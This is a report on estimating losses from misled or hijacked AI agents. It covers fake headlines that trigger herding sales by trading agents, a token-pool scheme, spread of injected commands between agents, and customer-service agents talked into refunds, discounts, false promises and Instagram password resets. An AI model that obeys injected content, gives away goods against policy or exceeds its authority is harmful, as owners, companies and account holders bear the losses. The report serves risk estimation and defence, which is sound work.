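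Leverage increases the loss as a share of the owner's money and can make a temporary loss permanent. If an owner with a $10,000 account holds a $16,000 position, a 10% fall in the price costs them 16% of their money. Suppose the broker sells the shares once the owner's stake is down to 25% of their value (an invented threshold). With $6,000 borrowed, this happens after the price has halved and the owner has lost $8,000. If the agent borrows $10,000 to use the full $20,000, it happens after the price has fallen by a third and the owner has lost about $6,700. Once the shares are sold, a later rise in the price doesn't recover the loss. Short selling, in which the agent sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back, has no limit on the loss because the price can keep rising.

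An attacker who can mislead the agent repeatedly can cause losses through trading costs alone, even if the price doesn't move. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a round trip (buying and then selling a $16,000 position) costs $20 for a large stock and $800 for a small token. One forced round trip on each of 42 trading days would cost $840 with the stock. With the token, each round trip costs 8% of a $10,000 account, so about eight would halve the account if the position shrinks along with it. The loss rate for such an attack works much as it does in the bill-paying example, with each round trip as one harmful action.

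Position size is the easiest part for an owner to control. In Wang and Saxena's main test, 95% of the successful attacks changed the agent's action, for example from holding to selling, and 5% changed only the quantity. They suggest capping how much the agent can change its position in one decision. A cap of $2,000 would cut the $820 loss in the table to about $100, even if the attack worked just as often.

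The recovery rate for an induced trade should be close to zero unless a contract provides otherwise. Finder compared the terms of five platforms that offer trading agents, including Robinhood, Public and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the investment risk with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers of US brokers, covers up to $500,000 per customer when a broker fails and assets are missing. It does not cover a fall in the value of an investment or a trade that the customer didn't intend. Robinhood notifies customers of each trade, which may help them sell quickly, but they still bear the cost of buying and selling.

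### Who gains, and what it costs them

In the Grok theft, the attacker needed an X account and a membership card, and got tokens with a quoted value of at least $150,000. In an induced trade, the owner's loss goes instead to whoever was on the other side of the trade, to the broker in fees, or to people who later buy the shares back cheaply.

To profit, the attacker has to hold a position too. They could buy shares, post false good news and sell to the agents that respond, or sell shares short, post false bad news and buy them back afterwards. Wang and Saxena estimate the profit from trading ahead of the agents at only about $10 per agent, or $10,000 with 1,000 agents. If the agents' orders moved the price by 0.5% (an invented figure), the attacker would need a $2 million position to earn that $10,000. The attacker also risks losing money if the price moves the other way, and a broker will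 have a record of the trades.

An attacker needs almost no capital if the agent can buy any token. Suppose, with invented amounts and ignoring fees, that an attacker creates a token for almost nothing and sets up a pool with $4,000 of real money. The attacker then uses false news to persuade an agent to spend $16,000 on the token. The pool now contains $20,000, and the attacker withdraws all of it, for a gain of $16,000. The agent is left with tokens that nobody will buy. The account's history shows an ordinary purchase at the market price, but the owner has lost everything the agent spent, as in a theft. An estimate should therefore assume an adverse price movement of 100%, unless software outside the model restricts the agent to a list of approved assets.

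## Many trading agents misled at once

If one fake headline misleads hundreds of agents that hold the same stock, they sell within a few minutes of each other, and each sale lowers the price that the next agent gets. The total loss can then be far larger than one account's loss multiplied by the number of accounts.

Wang and Saxena measured the effect in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* by simulating hundreds of agents that trade the way real models do. With 400 agents, one fake headline cost the owners 5.2% of their holdings, or $624,000 out of $12 million. A single agent selling its 300 shares in the same market would lower the price by 12 cents and cost its owner about $36. Multiplying that loss by 400 gives $14,400, less than a fortieth of the simulated loss.

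### How three models react to a headline

To give the agents realistic behaviour, Wang and Saxena first asked three cheap models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) to manage a position of 300 shares. They tested each model three times on each of 108 market situations. The situations combined various price changes over the previous five minutes with a position that was either new or already down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

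DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They almost always sold the whole position. In a smaller test with DeepSeek and Luna, a chief executive's resignation or a cut in the profit forecast worked about as well as the investigation.

Without a headline, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money. A market full of Luna agents can therefore start a crash but can't deepen one that began elsewhere, while DeepSeek agents can do both.

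### The simulated market

The simulation covers one stock for one hour, second by second. The stock is worth $100 throughout, so any lower price is a mistake with a measurable cost. In each second:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact starts at $0.0004 a share, which gives the 12 cents for 300 shares. It can rise fivefold when prices swing, to reflect the thinner trading in the US Flash Crash of May 2010, when prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. Value traders pull the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the stock trades below its value.

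Each agent starts with 300 shares, worth $30,000, and decides once every four minutes, with the agents deciding at different moments. TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, took slightly longer than that per decision when Wang and Saxena timed it. The agents buy and sell as often as their model did in the same situation in the earlier test.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hits the market. One is the fake headline, and the other two are large sales by someone who is not an attacker. The table shows how far the price had fallen at its lowest point, averaged over 50 runs.

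| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 220,000 shares sold over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The largest sale imitates the 2010 crash. With no attacker involved, DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the fall in price, and their owners ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares. On $12 million of holdings, that difference is $828,000.

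The results for the two large sales are less certain than those for the headline, because they depend on how often a model sells when it sees only a falling price. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers per model for each such situation. When they redrew the answers at random, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

### From rare to certain

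Wang and Saxena call a fall of at least 5% a flash crash. After the fake headline, its frequency rose steeply with the number of DeepSeek agents:

| Agents | Shares they hold | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 90,000 or more | 100% |

The rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

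A rough calculation explains most of the loss. The price stops falling when the value traders buy as fast as the agents sell, so:

average discount in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

In the simulation, the headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents, because 14 of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed read news. With 400 agents, about 373 sell a total of 112,000 shares within four minutes. At that rate of 467 shares a second, the average discount is $5.83 a share and the total loss is about $650,000, close to the simulated $624,000.

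If the number of agents doubles, they sell twice as many shares at twice the discount, so the loss quadruples. The loss also roughly quadrupled in the simulation, reaching about $2.5 million (10.5% of $24 million) with 800 agents. Each owner lost about $1,560 in the smaller group and $3,150 in the larger one, although each agent held the same position and reacted to the same headline.

Whether the fall counts as a crash depends on the lowest price, not the average. The same calculation gives an average discount of only $2.92 for 200 agents, but the price fell below $95 in 92% of runs because agents sell 300 shares at a time and several orders sometimes arrive within seconds of each other. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash.

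The price recovered within minutes, so owners whose agents had not sold would have lost nothing. The money the sellers lost went to the value traders who bought at the low price. An attacker who had sold the stock short before posting the headline would also have profited, without hijacking any agent in the narrow sense of giving it orders.

### Pauses, freezes and stop-losses

US exchanges already have a rule against sudden falls, called Limit Up-Limit Down. A large stock's price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market and ran the fake headline 300 times with 200 or 400 agents, and the rule never paused trading.

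This is because the average falls along with the price. In an invented example, the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the limit, 5% below that, is $91.96, so a price of $92 is still allowed. If the same drop took one minute, the limit would be about $94.24 and the price would hit it. Agents that sell over four minutes therefore don't trigger the pause, even though they sell too fast for the value traders to keep up.

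Three other safeguards worked better. A freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for a model's output. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third safeguard lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

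| Safeguard | Fake headline | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The sale alone causes a fall of 9.2%, so the freeze and the hard limits removed all of the further fall caused by the agents. The hard limits worked less well against the headline, where 6% of runs still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. Asking for a second source works only if that source is independent. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the first, 88% of runs crashed.

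When the agents instead used stop-loss orders that sold automatically at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents to the 3% loss that triggered their own orders, and those sales triggered still more. Adding the freeze did not prevent the collapse after the 2010-sized sale, because stop-loss orders bypass it. A stop-loss is a sensible precaution for one owner but dangerous if hundreds of owners set the same one, so Wang and Saxena recommend a limit that halts the agent without selling its shares.

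The freeze also stops harmless trading. In an hour with no shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because the agents' own orders can cause a fall sharp enough to trigger it.

### What the result depends on

Wang and Saxena changed one assumption at a time and counted how often the fake headline caused a crash with DeepSeek agents, or with a mixture of models in one test. (The first row shows 93% for 200 agents instead of 92% because it uses fewer runs.)

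| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Half the price impact | 13% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The timing of the agents' decisions affects the result most. Real agents don't all take exactly four minutes to decide. If their cycles range from one minute to ten, the fast agents have sold before the slow ones start, so the value traders have time to buy. This raises the number of agents needed to crash the market from about 200 to somewhere between 400 and 600. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

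The number of agents needed to crash the price also depends on market depth. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market ten times as deep, 3,000 agents crashed the price in nearly every run, but 2,000 seldom did. Wang and Saxena point out that the 1,500 agents needed in a market five times as deep are only about 1% of the agentic accounts at the broker Robinhood.

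That comparison overstates how close the danger is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood held roughly $1,700 in total. The 1,500 agents together hold $45 million, so 18% of the $250 million that Robinhood's customers had in such accounts would have to be in one stock and leave it within minutes. For the thinly traded stock, 300 agents hold $9 million, or 3.6% of the total, which is easier to imagine if many agents follow the same tip.

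The simulation's agents normally follow a table of measured probabilities, but this possible weakness turned out not to matter much. In a separate check, Luna made a fresh decision for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using the prices that earlier sales had produced. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same rate as with the table.

The behaviour of the other traders is harder to check. Value traders in the simulation always know that the stock is worth $100 and never run out of money. Real buyers might wait for the company to deny the story, and that delay would deepen the fall. But a quick denial, which the simulation does not include, could keep agents that had not yet sold from selling.

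### Lost market value and lost money

Reports of a crash usually give the fall in market value, which can be many times larger than what investors actually lose:

fall in market value = all existing shares × fall in price

realised loss = shares sold × average amount by which sellers were underpaid

The $136 billion figure for the White House hoax of 2013 is a fall in market value. Reuters calculated it by multiplying the S&P 500's total value of about $14.6 trillion by its 0.93% drop, according to International Business Times. The Associated Press (2013) reported that the turmoil lasted about five minutes, and Newsday reported that all the major indexes ended the day higher. Investors who didn't trade during those minutes lost nothing. If others had sold $2 billion of shares at an average of 0.5% below the earlier price (invented figures), their realised loss would have been $10 million.

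Both figures exist for an older hoax. On 25 August 2000, news organisations republished a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of computer network equipment. The release said the chief executive had resigned, the company was lowering its reported earnings and the SEC was investigating. Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in 16 minutes, during which investors traded 2.3 million shares, according to the SEC. Nasdaq then halted trading, and the stock closed at $105.75 after the hoax came to light.

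Market value fell by $2.2 billion, while investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). The realised loss was therefore 5% of the fall in market value. Dividing $2.2 billion by the fall in share price gives about 36 million shares, of which only 6% changed hands during the crash.

Even the $110 million is uncertain. Two weeks after the hoax, CNN (2000) reported an estimate of $50 million. If all 2.3 million shares had sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost $140 million compared with the earlier price. A loss of $110 million implies an average sale price of about $56, so either most of the sales came late in the price drop or the figure includes other losses, perhaps on options.

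Jakob, the hoaxer, made a little over $240,000, or about 0.2% of what investors lost. The damage from an attack therefore can't be estimated from what the attacker stands to gain.

Wang and Saxena also showed both hoaxes to their three models, with the company names changed where necessary. All three sold the whole position every time they saw the Emulex release. On the White House post, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna nearly always held and usually explained that the news needed confirmation. When the post named Barack Obama, as the original had, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax, so it seems to have remembered the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

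If agents react this way, the realised loss could be a much larger fraction of the fall in market value than it was for Emulex. In the simulated headline crashes, the 400 DeepSeek agents sold 63% of their shares at least 5% below value. The realised loss as a fraction of the fall would then depend largely on how much of the stock agents hold.

### Spread from agent to agent

In the simulation, agents affect each other only through the price. Agents can also pass on harmful messages, and then one hijacked agent can hijack others. Wang and Saxena borrow a formula from the study of computer worms and epidemics:

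R = readers per message × chance that a reader obeys the message and passes it on

R is the average number of new agents that each hijacked agent hijacks. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and one hijacked agent leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) hijacked agents, including itself. Suppose ten agents read each message and 5% of them pass it on (invented figures). Then R is 0.5 and the average total is two agents, so the expected loss is twice the loss from one agent. With 19 readers, R is 0.95 and the average total is 20 agents.

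When R is above 1, the spread may continue until no agents are left to mislead. Wang and Saxena use published rates at which models obey injected commands. At 10.7%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, ten readers per message are just enough to raise R above 1, but the chance of a lasting outbreak is only 14%, because most chains still die out by chance. With 20 readers, it is 85%. At 29.6%, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, four readers are enough to raise R above 1, and with ten, the chance of a lasting outbreak is 97%.

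These rates are probably too high for this purpose, since an agent that obeys a command may still fail to pass it on. They also come from older models. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 in a different test, the threshold would be 500 readers. An ordinary chain of agents would never have that many, but a public forum could. StockAgent, one of the 15 academic designs, shows every agent's posts to all the others.

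The formula assumes that each message reaches new agents and that their reactions are independent, so it describes only the early part of an outbreak. It also leaves out agents that sell because the price has fallen. Nobody has hijacked those agents, so searching for hijacked ones would not stop their selling.

### A risk that more agents do not dilute

An insurer normally becomes safer by covering more customers, because their losses rarely come in the same year. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10,000 (these figures are invented). The expected total loss is $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed about $1.2 million in one year out of a hundred, so the insurer needs to set aside about $120 per agent.

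Now suppose all the agents use the same model, and in one year out of a hundred an attack works on all of them. The expected loss is still $1 million, but the loss in the bad year is $100 million. To cover that loss, the insurer needs $10,000 per agent, and covering a million agents instead of 10,000 would not lower that amount.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this claim. In their theory, a shared model creates a minimum tail loss that remains however many agents there are, and backup agents built on the same model don't reduce it. They conclude that only prevention or less dependence on the shared model can lower this minimum. A deliberate attack is worse, because an attacker who can fool one copy of a model can fool them all with little extra effort, and so gains more when more agents use it.

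The mathematics shows that such a minimum exists but doesn't give its size, which depends on how often one fault affects every agent. Nagaraj and Lee call measuring that frequency with real data the main open problem. Agents that share a model may still have different instructions, news sources and holdings. When Wang and Saxena placed fake stories in an ordinary news feed, even the strongest ones did not change every decision.

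Using several models would help only if they failed on different attacks. In the simulation, the mixed population crashed almost as easily as the one with DeepSeek alone, because all three models sell in response to the headline. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The freeze and the hard limits worked in the simulation even when every agent used the same model. They count as prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense if they take effect before the irreversible trades go through.

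### What supervisors said in 2026

The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In April 2026, the Bank rejected the same committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations focused on herding, Insurance Journal reported in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

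In *Agents of change*, a speech from June 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers. She suggested market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches as a possible safeguard in case "faulty AI models cause market meltdown". This is probably the meltdown warning that Wang and Saxena cite, though Breeden presented it as a possibility to prepare for rather than a prediction. She also said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Phoebe Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, saw this as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

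Central banks are also building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs the project, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Breeden hopes to learn from it which features of an agent's design cause herding. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

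The best reply to these worries is that too few agents yet have enough authority to cause such harm. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Financial Policy Committee said in November that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey of financial firms published in October, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

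Those percentages count firms, but a crash depends on how much money the agents control in one stock. An agent that can only act "within set restrictions" may still be able to sell its whole position. The survey also does not cover the agents that retail customers connect to their own brokerage accounts, the kind Wang and Saxena simulate.

Some evidence also suggests that agents could make markets calmer. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in experimental markets priced an asset close to its true value and produced much smaller bubbles than people do. But the models' strategies also varied less than those of human traders. If these results hold in real markets, agents may cause fewer bubbles on their own but be more likely than people to make the same mistake when someone feeds them the same false news.

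## A customer-service agent that gives away money, data or promises

A customer-service agent usually handles smaller sums than a trading agent, but it can lose them in more ways. It also speaks for the company, so it can commit the company to something without moving any money. The table lists the main ways it can cause a loss.

| Route | What determines the amount | Where the company would find it |
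|---|---|---|
| Refunds and credits | Number of refunds × average value | Payment log: refunds with no matching return |
| Discounts and gift cards | Loss per discounted order; value of gift cards spent before the company cancels them | Order system: codes and cards that no employee approved |
| Promises | Customers who relied on a promise × cost of keeping it | Chat transcripts |
| Customer records | People whose data leaked × cost of informing and helping each one, plus any fines | Log of database queries |
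| Account takeovers | Number of accounts × what a thief can take from each | Log of password resets and changed email addresses |
| Computing costs | Number of answers × cost per answer | The AI provider's usage bill |

A shop can lose less than the face value of a discount its agent gives away. Suppose a product priced at $100 costs the shop $60 (invented figures) and someone talks the agent into 80% off. The shop receives $20 and loses $40 on the sale. If the buyer would otherwise have paid full price, the shop also misses a $40 profit, but someone who came only for the discount probably wouldn't have paid that. Store credit can also cost less than its face value. An $80 cash refund costs the shop $80, while $80 of credit costs it $48 in goods at the same margin, or nothing if the customer never uses it.

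Computing costs are the easiest loss to overlook, because the company incurs them even if the agent gives nothing away. In March 2026, an agent run by the restaurant chain Chipotle was answering coding questions. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company could have spent far more on those answers than on helping its customers, but gives no amount. If each answer cost 2 cents, an invented figure, 100,000 coding questions would cost $2,000.

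### A refund attack and its clean-up

In a hypothetical attack, a hijacked agent issues two false refunds of $80 each per minute. The retailer loses $160 a minute, or $57,600 if it takes six hours to stop the attack. With a $25,000 daily cap on refunds, the attack reaches the limit after about 156 minutes. The retailer recovers 40% of the $25,000, so its net direct loss is $15,000.

The agent handled 5,000 tickets (customer requests) during the six hours, and about 310 of them led to false refunds. If staff review every ticket by hand at $6 each, the review costs $30,000. That is twice the net direct loss of $15,000 and brings the total to $45,000.

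The table shows the effect of changing one factor. If tickets arrive at a steady rate, as assumed here, stopping the agent earlier leaves fewer to review.

| Change | Net direct loss | Ticket review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| No cap | $34,560 | $30,000 | $64,560 |
| Cap halved to $12,500 | $7,500 | $30,000 | $37,500 |
| Stopped after three hours | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
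| Stopped after one hour | $5,760 | $5,000 | $10,760 |
| Only 500 tickets to review | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 |

With the cap in place, the number of tickets matters most. Reviewing 1,000 tickets costs $6,000, as much as the retailer loses on $10,000 of false refunds after recoveries. Stopping the agent after three hours instead of six saves $15,000 in review but no refund money. The cheapest improvement may be an alarm when the agent reaches the cap. Stopping the agent then would leave about 2,200 tickets to review and reduce the total to $28,000. It would also help honest customers, because a retailer that doesn't notice the cap has been reached will refuse their refunds for the rest of the day.

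A full review may not be worth the money, because it costs $30,000 and the retailer recovers only $10,000. If the payment log links each refund to its ticket, staff can start with the 500 tickets that led to a refund, which costs $3,000. Stopping there is safe only if the agent could do nothing except send refunds. If it could also look up customers' records or change their accounts, someone has to check the other 4,500 tickets, or at least search the logs for those actions.

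The refund rate in this example may be too low for an organised attack. Unit 42 imagines criminals using bots to start 10,000 false returns in one hour. At $80 each, the refunds would total $800,000, though a $25,000 cap would stop them in less than two minutes. Unit 42 developed the scenario with the help of language models and doesn't present it as a real event. The attack also requires a payment system that sends the refund before anyone scans a returned parcel.

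### Promises the company may have to keep

The best-known case of a chatbot's promise costing a company money involved a very small sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not actually accept applications after travel. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

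In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal set damages at the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the promised fare would have cost. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. At a bereavement fare of C$380 each way, plus taxes and charges, they would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, so the case counts as a malfunction. The chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) identifies this ruling as the origin of companies' legal exposure for false chatbot answers.

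The number of customers misled matters more to a loss estimate than the C$651. A chatbot that gives one customer a false policy may give it to everyone who asks the same question. If 1,000 people (an invented number) had booked because of the same answer and all had claimed, the damages would have been about C$650,000. The losses wouldn't appear in the payment log until the claims arrived, so the company would have to search its chat transcripts to count the customers who had received the false answer.

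Someone who deliberately extracts a promise has a weaker claim than Moffatt did. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and a person who has spent an hour pressing an agent until it gave in will find that hard. The airline also lost partly because it cited contract terms that it never gave the tribunal. A company with a clear contract might do better, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

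Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that companies should generally have to keep their chatbots' promises. The argument rests on apparent authority, a legal rule that makes a company responsible for what it leads a reasonable customer to believe its agent may do, even if it never gave the agent that power. Hinojosa also thinks that a standard disclaimer should not release the company from the promise. But even Hinojosa considers one February 2026 case more straightforward because of how the customer behaved.

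The owner of a small British shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked its chatbot into an 80% discount. King of Computer Media's *UK E-commerce Giant Faces Legal Battle* (2026) adds that the customer first tested the chatbot's arithmetic and praised it, then turned to hypothetical discounts. The chatbot offered 25%, and later 80%, with a code it had made up. The order system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth over £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, although the customer had threatened to go to court.

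The shop lost no goods. If £8,000 was the full price, the customer would have paid £1,600 after the discount. If the goods had cost the shop £4,800 (an invented figure), keeping the promise would have lost it £3,200, which fits the owner's reported fear of losing thousands of pounds. An estimate made before the dispute ended should multiply that loss by the chance of incurring it. With an invented 10% chance of losing in court, the expected loss was £320, plus the owner's time. The facts of this case come from one anonymous post.

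Some promises have no upper limit on what they could cost the company. At one of Anthropic's experimental shops, an engineer asked to lock in a price for onions in January. An agent called Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. The shop would have owed $260 if the price had doubled, and more if it had risen further. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

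### Goods given away

Anthropic's shops are the best-documented cases of people talking an agent into giving goods away. In the first experiment, in 2025, employees persuaded the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, over Slack to issue discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. Anthropic says Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

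OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos* puts the shop's loss at over $200. The steepest drop in the shop's value came from metal cubes, which the chatbot, Claudius, had priced without research.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made Seymour Cash responsible for approving financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many.

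A company that measured only discounts would have thought the problem nearly solved. Suppose a shop gave 100 discounts at $2 each and 20 refunds at $10 each (invented figures), losing $400. After the same percentage changes, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, and lose $640. Anthropic's shop did become more profitable in the second phase, possibly in spite of Seymour Cash. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering.

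Documented direct losses from persuading a customer-service agent to do something it shouldn't therefore remain small. The largest is the loss of more than $1,000 that The Decoder reported from The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and no public case comes close to the hypothetical $25,000 refund attack. Larger losses may well have gone unreported, because companies have little reason to publicise refund fraud. Digital Today quotes an IBM vice president, Suja Viswesan, on a customer-service agent that ignored its refund policy and approved refunds by itself, but the account includes neither the company's name nor an amount.

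### Stolen accounts and customer records

The biggest recent incidents involved accounts and data. Meta had an AI support assistant for people locked out of Instagram. In spring 2026, attackers asked it to send password reset links for other people's accounts to the attackers' own email addresses, and it did. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people.

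That number may be too high. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted everyone whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor login (a second check besides the password), and whose account someone then probably entered. In some cases, that person may have been the owner. Two-factor login blocked the attack, so the number of accounts at risk was the number without it.

Accounts differ on whether this was a hijacking. News reports said that hackers had tricked the assistant. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) says the tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the incident to a bug in separate code, which should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. The British shop's chatbot was just as easy to persuade, but the order system behind it rejected the false code. A loss estimate should therefore account for what the software behind an agent will accept,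 since tests of the model alone would have missed the bug at Meta.

The value of the stolen accounts is much less certain than their number. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers claimed to have taken short, sought-after account names with a resale value of more than $500,000. That averages about $25 across the 20,225 accounts, but a few names probably make up most of the value, and an ordinary account may be worth almost nothing to a thief. Any loss would fall on the account holders or buyers of the stolen names, not on Meta.

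Meta's costs came from switching off the assistant, cancelling the outstanding reset links, making affected users prove their identity and notifying them. At an invented figure of $10 a person, this would cost about $202,000. The attackers could also access messages and photos in the accounts, and Meta did not know what they had looked at.

The average over the 44 days before discovery was about 460 accounts a day. The true pace was probably uneven, because instructions for the attack began to spread on the messaging service Telegram only on 31 May. It is also uncertain when the attack ended. Meta says it disabled the tool that day, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that two days later more users said they had lost their accounts. They may only have noticed then, or the attack may still have worked, as some people on Telegram claimed.

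Attackers can also steal customer data through an agent's database connections without talking to the agent. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, connects to their customer databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens, the digital keys for those connections, to copy data from the databases. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

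Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the thieves searched the copied data for passwords and keys to cloud services, which customers sometimes include when they ask for technical help. A price per leaked record works badly here, because one support ticket with a working key can be worth more to a thief than thousands of names and phone numbers. The key may lead to a second theft, which an estimate for the chat agent could easily leave out.

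The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could check which data the attackers had taken. The known thefts began on 8 August, and Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* says the attackers had already had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June.

Neither Google's report nor the news coverage gives a total cost. If each of 700 organisations spent 100 staff hours at $80 an hour (both invented figures) on checking logs and replacing keys, the total would be $5.6 million, or $8,000 each. That total is far more than anyone has documented for false refunds or discounts, and none of it would be a direct loss.

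### The cost of switching the agent off

After an incident, the agent may stay offline for much longer than the attack lasted. Salesloft took Drift offline in September 2025, and the chatbot disappeared from its customers' websites, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025). A single wrong answer can also lead a company to take its agent offline. In July 2026, the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap shut down its agent after the agent confirmed a mistyped price to one customer, Mitchell reports.

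To estimate the cost of downtime, a company first needs the number of contacts that the agent would have handled:

contacts without an agent = contacts per hour × share the agent handles × hours offline

Suppose the retailer from the refund example receives 1,000 contacts an hour, twelve hours a day, and the agent handles five in six of them. All figures in this example are invented. If the agent is offline for a day, 10,000 contacts are left for staff. They answer 4,000 at $6 each, which costs $24,000, ignoring the small saving on computing from not running the agent. The other 6,000 go unanswered.

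If 5% of those 6,000 people would have placed a $100 order, the retailer misses 300 orders that day. But if two thirds of these customers order later, it loses only 100 sales. At a profit of $30 each, the loss is $3,000. Counting all 300 orders at full price would give $30,000, ten times too much. The share of sales that are delayed rather than lost depends on the product. Someone who needs a flight tomorrow will book with another airline, while someone who wants a jacket may wait a day.

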